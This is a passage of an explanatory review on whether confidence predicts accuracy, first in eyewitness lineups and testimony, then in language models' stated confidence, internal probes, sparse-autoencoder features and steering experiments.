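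A simple model of memory explains why confidence predicts accuracy under these conditions. Each face gives the witness some feeling of a match. If the feeling is strong enough, the witness picks that face, and a stronger feeling makes the witness more confident. In a fair lineup, the culprit's face is usually the only one that can produce a very strong feeling of a match. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with a case in which 37% of culprits and 2% of innocent people exceed the threshold for high confidence, while 13% of culprits and 9% of innocent people fall in the range for low confidence. If culprits and innocent people are equally common, a high-confidence pick is right 37 / 39, or 95%, of the time, and a low-confidence pick is right 13 / 22, or 59%, of the time.

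An unfair lineup weakens the link between confidence and accuracy because an innocent suspect can also be a strong match to the witness's memory. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with biased ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 86% when every lineup member had the feature or had that area covered, and about 66% when only the suspect had the feature. Even the 86% is well below the usual figure for fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells had no explanation for it.

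The evidence for the other conditions is less direct. Studies showed that a lineup officer's behaviour can change a witness's confidence, but Wixted and Wells had no detailed measurements of how much this reduces accuracy at high confidence. They are more definite that low confidence is a warning of error, however well the police ran the lineup.

### Confidence in real police lineups

In experiments, researchers know who the culprit is, but participants know that nothing depends on their choice. Police records show the choices of real witnesses, though nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty. Researchers can still learn from how often witnesses pick fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. If witnesses were only guessing, a six-person lineup with one suspect would produce, on average, five filler picks for every suspect pick.

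In a study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, 26 witnesses made rapid and completely certain identifications from lineups of strangers. Of these, 25 picked the suspect, compared with about four expected from guessing. Less confident witnesses picked the suspect about 60% of the time. A larger study in Houston covered 348 lineups in robbery cases. Highly confident witnesses picked 72 suspects and 17 fillers. If the lineups were fair, witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one of the five fillers, which implies that about 17 / 5, or roughly 3, of the 72 suspects were innocent. That puts accuracy at about 96%, and a fuller statistical model gave 97%. The model's estimate for witnesses with low confidence was about 50%.

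This reasoning assumes that the lineups were fair. If innocent suspects attracted twice as many picks as a typical filler, about 7 of the 72 would have been innocent, and accuracy would have been about 91%. To check for such bias, the researchers gave 30 of the Houston lineups to people who had only the witness's description of the culprit, and these people picked the suspect no more often than chance. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) also tested a model that allowed innocent suspects to stand out, and it fitted the Houston data no better than the original. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't show whether any individual suspect was guilty.

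Accuracy also depends on how often the police put the right person in the lineup. The laboratory averages are for conditions in which half of all lineups include the culprit. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an identification of the suspect is right are proportional to the odds of guilt before the lineup. If 35% of suspects are guilty, as the Houston model estimated for that city, and witnesses otherwise behave the same way, accuracy falls from 97.1% to about 95% at high confidence and from 63.7% to 49% at low confidence. If 10% are guilty, high-confidence accuracy falls to 79%. Wixted and Mickes tested the estimation method on laboratory data by hiding which lineups included the culprit, and it estimated shares of 45% and 60% when the true shares were 50% and 61%.

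Confidence can be reliable across all cases but much less reliable in the subset that someone has to judge, because of what happens after the lineup. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 2% are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial while 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones accept plea deals, only 294 guilty suspects go to trial, and about 40% of the defendants that juries see are innocent. They chose these numbers to make a point, and with other assumptions the accuracy at trial was 96%.

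### Poor views and young witnesses

Since 2017, the dispute has mostly been about witnesses who saw little. Wixted and Wells suggested that a poor view should make confident identifications rarer without making them much less accurate, because a witness with a weak memory will seldom feel that a face matches it strongly. Wixted and Mickes examined this using data from Ayala, Smith and Wells, who had 6,230 people watch a culprit at simulated distances from 10 to 210 feet. The share of participants who picked a suspect with high confidence fell from 33% at 10 feet to less than 3% at 210 feet.

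| Distance | Confident picks that were of the suspect | Confident suspect picks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 60 feet | 88% | 98% |
| 110 and 160 feet | 73% | 96% |
| 210 feet | Just over half | 89% |

Both sides can find support in this table. Suspect accuracy barely changed until the greatest distance, as Wixted and Mickes emphasise. But at 210 feet almost half of the confident witnesses picked a filler, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi had found a similar pattern in the Houston records, where the share of confident picks that were of the suspect fell from 87% with a good view to 71% with a poor one. They concluded that poor viewing conditions make even confident witnesses less accurate. That is true of witnesses' choices overall, but it doesn't follow that many confidently identified suspects were innocent.

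The evidence is most limited for witnesses with the worst views. Lockamyeir and colleagues found that high-confidence suspect picks were only 63% accurate at 20 metres, but just 19 of 1,194 participants made such a pick. Wixted and Mickes object that a few careless participants could have produced this result. Their own figure of 89% at 210 feet is also uncertain because it comes from 33 picks. Simple 95% intervals are about 41% to 81% for the 63% figure and about 74% to 96% for the 89% figure.

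Wixted and Mickes explain the overall pattern by proposing that witnesses who know they had a poor view require a stronger match before they claim to be sure. This takes some insight into one's own memory, which young children may lack. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, showed 842 children and 213 adults a staged theft through virtual-reality headsets. Participants saw the two thieves for either 6 or 34 seconds and then viewed a lineup for each, one with the thief present and one without. Memory was poor in every group, even after the longer exposure. The table combines results from both lineups and both exposure times.

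| Age | Responses with the highest confidence rating | Suspect accuracy at that rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 32% | 52% |
| 9–13 | 11% | 71% |
| 18 and over | 4% | Too few to estimate |

The adults rarely said they were very sure, which was appropriate given how little they remembered. The youngest children said so in almost a third of their responses, although their confident suspect picks were hardly better than chance. The figure for older children comes from only six correct picks. In an earlier experiment with better viewing conditions, Winsor and colleagues found high-confidence accuracy of 87% at ages 4–6, 91% at 7–9 and 97% at 10–17. Young children's confidence can evidently be informative when their memories are good, but it doesn't seem to fall enough when their memories are poor.

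Moore and colleagues take these results as evidence that pristine testing doesn't guarantee accurate confidence. They also list adult experiments in which high-confidence accuracy fell below 95%, some of them under ordinary conditions such as a ten-minute delay or witnesses over 30. Fitzgerald and colleagues also argue that dividing wrong picks by the size of the lineup assumes the lineup is perfectly fair, and so overestimates accuracy at high confidence. The usual 97% figure may therefore be somewhat too high even for laboratory experiments.

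Some critics also worry that courts will take the message to be "confidence trumps all". Wixted and Mickes reject that reading and recommend considering other evidence, such as how quickly the witness decided. Others think the original claim was too cautious in one respect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argued that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions aren't pristine, and may be more useful to a jury than knowing whether conditions were pristine. These positions are compatible if more confident identifications are usually more accurate, but the accuracy at a given level of confidence varies with the circumstances. In the terms used for language models, confidence would then still discriminate between correct and incorrect identifications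 under some conditions where it is poorly calibrated.

### Hedges and pauses in testimony

Witnesses in lineup experiments usually rate their confidence, but witnesses also reveal doubt through the way they speak. Lindholm and colleagues interviewed people about a staged crime and found more pauses, fillers such as "uh", and hedges such as "maybe" in incorrect statements than in correct ones. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson, 2019) repeated the experiment with 22 students, who watched a one-minute film of a stabbing and then answered open questions such as how the first man was dressed. The researchers checked each statement against the film, counted its hedges, and recorded any pause longer than two seconds as a delay. Afterwards, the students rated their confidence in the details they had reported.

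Hedges and delays both predicted errors. In separate statistical models of 478 statements, the estimated chance of being right was about 85% for a statement without hedges, 75% with one hedge and 61% with two. It was 83% without a delay and 66% with one. Sounds such as "uh" didn't significantly predict accuracy. Hedges and delays helped predict accuracy even after accounting for the students' confidence ratings.

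The researchers explain these results through *retrieval effort*. A clear memory tends to come to mind quickly, while a weak one takes longer to recover. That difficulty makes the witness pause and say "I think", and it also makes an error more likely. Listeners can therefore use hedges to judge accuracy, even though hedges don't cause or prevent errors. This account fits the data, but the experiments measured effort only through its supposed signs and didn't vary it directly.

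According to *cue-utilization theory*, people can't directly observe how strong a memory is, so they base their confidence on cues such as how easily the memory comes to mind. If so, the cues should account for much of the relationship between confidence and accuracy. In Lindholm and colleagues' original data, hedges accounted for all of it. In Gustafsson and colleagues' replication, effort cues accounted for only part of it, and confidence still helped to predict accuracy after the researchers controlled for those cues.

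Ease of recall can mislead people when something other than a good memory produces it. Kelley and Lindsay showed participants possible answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. Participants were quicker to give the answers they had seen, and more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong. Retelling the same story might have a similar effect in real testimony. In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) tested this by interviewing 56 people immediately after they watched a filmed assault and again two weeks later. On four occasions between the interviews, half of them wrote down everything they remembered.

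Rehearsal made people more confident in their incorrect memories, which evidently made confidence a weaker sign of accuracy. Hedges and delays still predicted accuracy in both interviews, including among the people who had rehearsed. But they rehearsed by writing four accounts over two weeks, which is much less preparation than many witnesses go through before a trial.

Seale-Carlisle and colleagues (2022), in *The Language of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses*, found that a classifier could use witnesses' statements of confidence to help separate right identifications from wrong ones. Greenspan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, trained a model to sort such statements by level of confidence. It classified 71% correctly, and its classifications predicted accuracy about as well as the witnesses' own numerical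 ratings. Vague statements also carried information of their own. So ordinary language can measure confidence about as well as a number, provided the words still reflect the witness's memory.

### How feedback inflates confidence

In 1998, Wells and Bradfield showed that a casual remark can break the link between a witness's confidence and memory. In experiments of this kind, witnesses make a mistaken identification and then hear a comment such as "Good, you identified the suspect". A 2014 meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass found that such comments raise witnesses' confidence in their choice by about one standard deviation. The comment comes after the choice, so it can't make the choice more accurate.

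Feedback raises confidence less in accurate witnesses than in mistaken ones, so it narrows the gap in confidence between them. If half of the witnesses are right, a correlation of 0.41 means that accurate witnesses are about 0.9 standard deviations more confident than mistaken ones. If confidence is also normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.74. Suppose feedback raises mistaken witnesses' confidence by one standard deviation and accurate witnesses' by half of one. The gap shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations, and the AUROC falls to about 0.61. If feedback instead raised everyone's confidence equally, only calibration would change, as with a uniform shift in a model's confidence.

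The experiments usually ask witnesses how confident they *were* at the time of the identification, so the inflated answers also show that feedback distorts witnesses' memory of their earlier doubt. Thompson wrote in 2000 that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked Cotton's photograph. Feedback also changes witnesses' reports of how good their view was and how much attention they paid. A court therefore can't find out how confident a witness originally was by asking later, or check the answer against the witness's account of the view.

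Witnesses don't seem to notice the influence of feedback. Most participants in Wells and Bradfield's experiments denied that it had affected their answers, and those who denied it were affected as much as those who didn't. The person giving feedback may not notice either. Garrioch and Brimacombe gave lineup administrators a neutral script but led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, though the culprit was never in the lineup. Witnesses who happened to choose the expected person became much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no expectation. All of the administrators said they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses said they had received none.

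The effect of a remark seems to depend as much on what the witness infers from it as on the words. Dysart, Lawson and Rainey found that praise such as "you have been a really great witness" inflated the confidence of mistaken witnesses, but not when the witnesses knew that the administrator had no idea who the suspect was. Praise from someone who doesn't know the answer gives the witness no reason to feel more certain. This is a reason to tell witnesses about blind testing as well as to use it.

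Smalarz and Wells (2014) tested how confirming feedback to witnesses affects the people who judge their testimony. In *Post-Identification Feedback to Eyewitnesses Impairs Evaluators' Abilities to Discriminate Between Accurate and Mistaken Testimony*, they filmed witnesses who had made accurate or mistaken identifications, some of whom had received confirming feedback. Other participants watched the films and decided whom to believe. They believed accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but believed both at nearly the same rate when the witnesses had received it. This happened because the feedback made the testimony less informative, not because the evaluators had become worse at reading people.

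In this experiment, observers couldn't compensate for a witness's inflated confidence by noticing other signs, such as a hesitant manner or a vague description. Recording the first statement on video would preserve the original signs, though jurors might still accept a witness's excuse for having sounded unsure.

### When a marker is evidence

These findings support a general principle: a marker is evidence of accuracy as long as the process that determines accuracy also produces the marker. For witnesses, that process is memory retrieval. A strong and genuine memory tends to produce both a right answer and a confident one, while a weak memory tends to produce errors, pauses and hedges. If nothing else connects the marker to accuracy, and the relationships are roughly linear, the strength of the evidence is a product:

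correlation of marker with accuracy = correlation of marker with memory strength × correlation of memory strength with accuracy

If the two correlations on the right are 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the marker's correlation with accuracy is 0.42. The product is small if either correlation is small, so a weakness in either one can break the link between the marker and accuracy.

Confirming feedback breaks the link between a witness's confidence and their memory, because the confidence then depends partly on what the officer said, while the memory is no better than before. Young children's confidence appears to have a related weakness, since it doesn't fall enough when their memory is poor. Measuring confidence more carefully wouldn't help in either case, because the witness sincerely feels the confidence they report.

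An unfair lineup breaks the link between how strongly a face matches the witness's memory and whether the identification is accurate. The witness may faithfully report a feeling of recognition that is misleading. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison because of this kind of error. The police suspected him because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help, and he also closely resembled the real attacker. Seeing a suspect repeatedly can have the same effect, because the witness's confidence then honestly reflects familiarity that comes mostly from earlier lineups and hearings rather than the crime.

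The principle doesn't cover every way confidence can become informative. Suppose a witness learns that a second witness independently picked the same person. This doesn't improve the first witness's memory, but it is evidence about the suspect, so the first witness may reasonably become more confident. However, a jury that hears from both witnesses and treats their confidence as independent would count the second identification twice. The listener needs to know which evidence the confidence reflects, as well as how strong it is.

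A shared cause also doesn't guarantee that a marker is well calibrated. A witness's hedges can follow retrieval effort closely even if the witness hedges far too seldom, and a listener who knows this habit can allow for it. Correcting the average level of confidence doesn't necessarily make confidence more informative. *"I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It"* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) found that telling people about their overconfidence lowered their confidence but improved neither their calibration nor their resolution. A general warning gives people a reason to be less sure but doesn't identify which of their memories are wrong.

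## Does a model's stated confidence come from its own sense of whether it is right?

A witness's hedges are informative because a weak memory tends to cause both the hedge and the error. A language model's hedges and percentages could be informative too if they come from an internal state that tracks whether the answer is right. Steering the model to hedge more might then reveal doubt it doesn't usually express. If its stated confidence has some other source, more hedging won't help readers find the errors.

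### Stated percentages in 2026

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model did better.

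Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than that, as Model B did in the earlier example with a Brier score of 0.24. But Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 must include at least 0.117 of calibration error, because the part of the score that reflects how unpredictable the outcomes are can't exceed 0.25.

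Models with the same ECE can also differ greatly in discrimination. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), GPT-4o was right on 76.2% of questions about tables and stated 99.5% confidence on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 65.5% and stated 88.9%. Their ECEs were almost identical, at 0.234 and 0.235, but GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.522, barely better than chance, while Gemini's was 0.812. Gemini was overconfident too, but its stated confidence tended to be higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

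Overconfidence also depends on difficulty. Models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average. They were underconfident on one easy group of questions, stating 80.5% confidence when they were right 92.0% of the time, and became more overconfident as the questions got harder. Their confidence changed too little with difficulty, although it followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

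Researchers often compare stated confidence with *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them, but their results appear to conflict. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence had a worse ECE than token probabilities in every model, by 0.29 to 0.58. In preliminary tests, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) also found token probabilities better calibrated. But when Miao and Ungar tested three models on maths problems, the ECE was 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence.

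The type of task probably explains much of this. When a model picks A, B, C or D directly, the probability of the letter reflects how close the choice was. When it writes out a solution first, the solution already determines the final answer, so the model assigns that answer a probability near 1 even if the solution contains a mistake.

### Measuring doubt by disagreement

To find out whether a model's wording reflects its internal uncertainty, researchers need a measure of that uncertainty that doesn't depend on the wording. *Semantic entropy* is a common choice. The researcher asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

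semantic entropy = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose we ask a model ten times for England's 29th largest city, and it answers Bournemouth seven times, Middlesbrough twice and Swindon once. "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth" count as the same answer. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Semantic entropy measures inconsistency rather than error. A model that repeats one wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0, and so does a model that says "I don't know" ten times, even though that answer expresses doubt.

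This second problem matters for Ji and colleagues' results. They had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed, and compared the scores with semantic entropy on three sets of short factual questions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B before any steering.

| Question set | Correlation of expressed doubt with semantic entropy | Questions refused | Expressed doubt, incorrect | Expressed doubt, correct |
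|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 5.4% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| NQ-Open | 0.38 | 9.1% | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.05 | 42.8% | 0.61 | 0.17 |

Refusals probably explain why the correlation between expressed doubt and internal uncertainty was only 0.05 on PopQA, since they combine high expressed doubt with low entropy. They probably also count as incorrect responses, which would help explain why expressed doubt differed more between incorrect and correct responses on PopQA than on the other sets. In Mistral-7B, too, the correlation was lower on sets with more refusals, falling from 0.46 to 0.24 to 0.15. Those sets were also harder, so these figures can't separate the effect of refusals from that of difficulty.

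The two measures also carry partly different information. On PopQA, semantic entropy alone predicted Llama's hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.71, and adding expressed doubt raised this to 0.76. For Qwen2.5-7B, expressed doubt predicted hallucinations on the same dataset much better than semantic entropy did (0.76 against 0.53), so a measure taken from repeated answers is not always more accurate than the doubt a model expresses.

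Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if a model's "perhaps" means something different from a person's. They used 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged how well the sentences containing it agreed with the model's other answers to the same question. The averages for different hedges were close together, with a standard deviation of 8–29% of their mean. They also shifted from one dataset to another. In most models, a given hedge went with more agreement on the datasets where the model was more accurate.

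The order of the hedges was more stable than their exact meanings, but largely because unhedged sentences differed from hedged ones. In Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reader of that model's answers can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

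### Two directions at right angles

Miao and Ungar make the strongest case that stated confidence and accuracy are separate inside a model. They had models attempt each problem 50 times and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the share of attempts that were right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 when they sorted the questions into bins. On new questions, it explained up to 55% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.74.

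Miao and Ungar trained a second probe on a different prompt, which asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. This probe predicted the stated rating even better, explaining up to 85% of the variance. They compared the two probes by the *cosine similarity* of their weights, which is 1 for weights that point the same way, 0 for weights at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model contains the information needed for honest confidence, but that the process that produces the rating does not use it.

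The cosine by itself is weak evidence for this. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. That is about 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and Qwen2.5-7B's activations have a similar number. Two unrelated directions would therefore have a cosine near zero, but a cosine near zero is also common between directions whose outputs are closely related.

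This is because the correlation between two probes' outputs depends on how the activations vary as well as on the weights:

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for how familiar the topic is and one for how common the answer is, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across questions. Two probes that each used a different one of these numbers would have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine would be 0, but their outputs would correlate at 0.9. The cosine equals the correlation only if all the numbers in the activation vary equally and independently, which they don't in language models.

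Miao and Ungar's second measure gave a different result. They built one direction for stated confidence and another for accuracy by taking differences between average activations, as is done for a steering vector. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these *contrastive* directions reached 0.26, so they were partly aligned.

Their best evidence is in an appendix. When they removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, a probe could no longer predict accuracy at all, but a probe for stated confidence still explained 96–99% as much variance as before. This test does account for how the activations vary. If no weighted sum of what remains correlates with accuracy, then the surviving prediction of stated confidence can't correlate with it either. In these small models, most of what determined the rating therefore had little to do with whether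 the model could solve the problem. But the separation wasn't complete, because removing the confidence directions reduced the variance the accuracy probe explained by up to 28%.

When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in response to a single prompt, the contrastive directions opposed each other, with a cosine of −0.63 at one layer. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for engagement. But their prompt put the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the instruction to do both tasks. For example, that instruction could have led the model to give higher ratings to the kinds of problem it usually gets wrong.

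Other researchers have found information in activations that is missing from stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether its final output looked plausible. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A lower ECE doesn't imply better discrimination, however, as the earlier examples showed.

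### Features for uncertainty and for error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separation at a finer scale. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to reconstruct an activation accurately by combining a few patterns, called *features*, from a large learned set. Using few features at a time makes each one more likely to match one recognisable concept. For Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 possible features, most of them inactive on any given text.

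Patel and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and measured its uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the four options. They kept the most and least certain quarters of the questions. Compared with confident right answers, uncertainty features were more active on uncertain right answers, incorrectness features were more active on confident wrong answers, and mixed features were more active on both. To suppress a feature, they set it to zero and passed the changed activation to the later layers.

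| Group | Features found in Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | The most damaging single feature cut accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Accuracy changed by −0.03 points on average |
| Mixed | 102 | Suppressing 55 selected features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 |

The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-9B, although suppressing the selected mixed features raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model and that the mixed features harm its output.

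It is doubtful that the suppressed features were harming the model. An entropy of 0.21 is roughly that of a model that puts 95% on one option and 5% on another, so after the suppression Llama-3.1-8B was nearly certain of most answers but still got 37% of them wrong. Accuracy rose slightly, but calibration almost certainly became much worse. The accuracy gain also depended on how the features were chosen. Patel and colleagues used 55 features whose suppression had reduced entropy without lowering accuracy in earlier tests. When they selected features for reducing entropy alone, accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

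The groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median instead of using the extreme quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that group, and most of the others became mixed. The mixed features were also the best predictors of errors. Three of them, from one layer, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.79, while the incorrectness features stayed near chance. So the features that best predicted correctness also tracked uncertainty, which is evidence of a connection between the two.

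The experiment gave the model an "I don't know" option but didn't measure its stated confidence. The model answered 91.2% of the questions and got 63.7% of those right. A classifier using the three mixed features selected 89.6% of the questions, with 66.0% accuracy, a small difference at similar coverage. The classifier's main advantage was that it could be much more selective, with 81.3% accuracy on the 52.8% of questions it rated safest.

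### Confidence stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how a model produces a confidence rating. In its experiments, Gemma 3 27B saw a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier and chose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

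The model might work out the rating only when the prompt asks for it, or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete. The prompt had a line break directly after the answer, before any mention of confidence. Since a language model processes text in order, its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the rating was already there in several ways:

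- They added a confidence direction at the line break, and the rating changed. It did not change when they steered at the next token or just before the answer.
- They corrupted the answer's activations, which drove the rating down to the lowest class, and then restored the original activation at the line break alone. This recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none.
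- They copied the line-break activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the rating fell. Copying in the other direction raised it.
- They blocked the position that produces the rating from using the question and the answer, which had no more effect than a control. With a shorter prompt, blocking it from using the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control.

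Together, these results show that the model assesses its answer while finishing it, stores the result just after the answer, and reads it out later to produce the rating. They are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they come from changing the stored information and observing the effect on the rating. The recovery was only partial, so other routes probably contribute.

The stored assessment was also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six statistics of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and the line-break activation explained another 38%. That 38% is variance in the ratings and may have nothing to do with correctness, so it doesn't show that the model has a richer sense of whether it is right. Average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.75, predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did.

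### Confidence in the answer or readiness to stand by it

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models first answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without written reasoning, worded ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53–0.65, compared with 0.62–0.80 for token probabilities. The ratings predicted the later choice better than correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC, while the difference for token probabilities was only 0.02. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but had almost no relationship with correctness.

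Kumaran interprets a rating as the model's readiness to stand by its answer, but a mistaken belief about correctness could produce much the same pattern. A person's belief that it will rain predicts whether they take an umbrella better than it predicts rain, but it's still a belief about rain. Removing what the ratings share with token probabilities shows that the ratings have another source, but not whether that source is a disposition to commit or a second, poor judgement of the answer. Either way, a reader learns less about correctness than the rating suggests. The choice to stand by an answer was not arbitrary, though, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

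*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a sense of how much stated confidence overlaps with token-based confidence. Activations just before the answer to a multiple-choice question explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Token-based confidence could explain about 12 of those 39 percentage points, but not the other 27.

### A reading that fits all four studies

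The four main studies measured different things at different times, which removes much of the apparent conflict between them.

| Study | Models | Internal measure | Stated or expressed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | 7–8 billion parameters | Probe for the share of attempts that are right | Percentage, before solving |
| Ji and colleagues | 7–8 billion | Semantic entropy | Doubt in the wording of the answer |
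| Patel and colleagues | 8–9 billion | Entropy over four options, and correctness | None |
| Kumaran and colleagues | 27 billion, with tests at 7 and 24 billion | Activation just after the answer | Rating, after answering |

Model size alone can't explain the disagreement, because both groups studied Qwen2.5-7B. Kumaran and colleagues found the same storage position in the version trained to follow instructions, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.65. Miao and Ungar found near-orthogonal probes in the base version.

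Timing explains this better. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the position of a confidence statement determines what information it can reflect, so a rating given before the answer can't reflect an assessment of that answer. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe applied just before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in the model's later confidence rating, while one applied just after the answer explained about 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on maths problems also became informative only after it had solved them. Miao and Ungar therefore studied stated confidence before the answer, when the least information was available. But their accuracy probe worked well at that point, so the model had useful information that its rating didn't reflect.

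All four studies fit best with the interpretation that stated confidence has a real internal source that contains only part of the model's information about whether it is right. This would explain why the ratings closely follow a stored assessment but only moderately predict correctness. It is also consistent with the other findings: probes find information missing from the ratings, wording correlates moderately with semantic entropy, and some features track both uncertainty and error.

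More information may be lost when the model turns its assessment into words or numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to describe simulated predictions with phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models' phrases often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers, even when the prompt stated those numbers. The study's score also penalised models for leaving phrases unused, so the poor results may partly reflect models using too few phrases.

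In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found signs of inflation at the same stage in two models with 3 billion parameters. When they replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one and asked for its confidence again, the model sometimes became less confident. In those cases, they traced the preference for high ratings to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Cutting less than 1% of the network's connections removed about three quarters of that preference. Because they chose these cases deliberately, the result doesn't show how often confidence moves the wrong way. It fits Kumaran's account, since the model had not chosen the right answer itself.

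None of the four main studies tracked a single model's accuracy signal and stored assessment while it rated the same questions both before and after answering. The timing explanation therefore rests on comparisons between different models and tasks.

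## What changes when a model is steered to express more uncertainty?

If a model's stated confidence reflects only some of the information in its activations about whether its answer is correct, steering that confidence might bring out more of the information, or it might only raise or lower the number. The simplest experiment applies the same steering strength to every question.

### The same push for every question

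Miao and Ungar asked models to rate their chance of answering a question correctly, without answering it, and added a confidence vector while the models wrote their ratings. The table gives the average stated confidence on TriviaQA, in percent.

| Strength α | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 17.8 | 34.5 | 45.5 |
| −0.25 | 30.6 | 42.8 | 55.5 |
| 0 | 48.1 | 56.2 | 60.6 |
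| +0.25 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| +0.75 | 87.7 | 94.5 | 67.8 |

Llama answered the questions in a separate pass without steering, so its accuracy could not change while its average confidence rose by 70 points between the first row and the last. For any accuracy between 18% and 88%, some steering strength in this range would make its average confidence match. That would remove overconfidence on average, as in the step from model A to model B, but the ratings might still not separate right answers from wrong ones.

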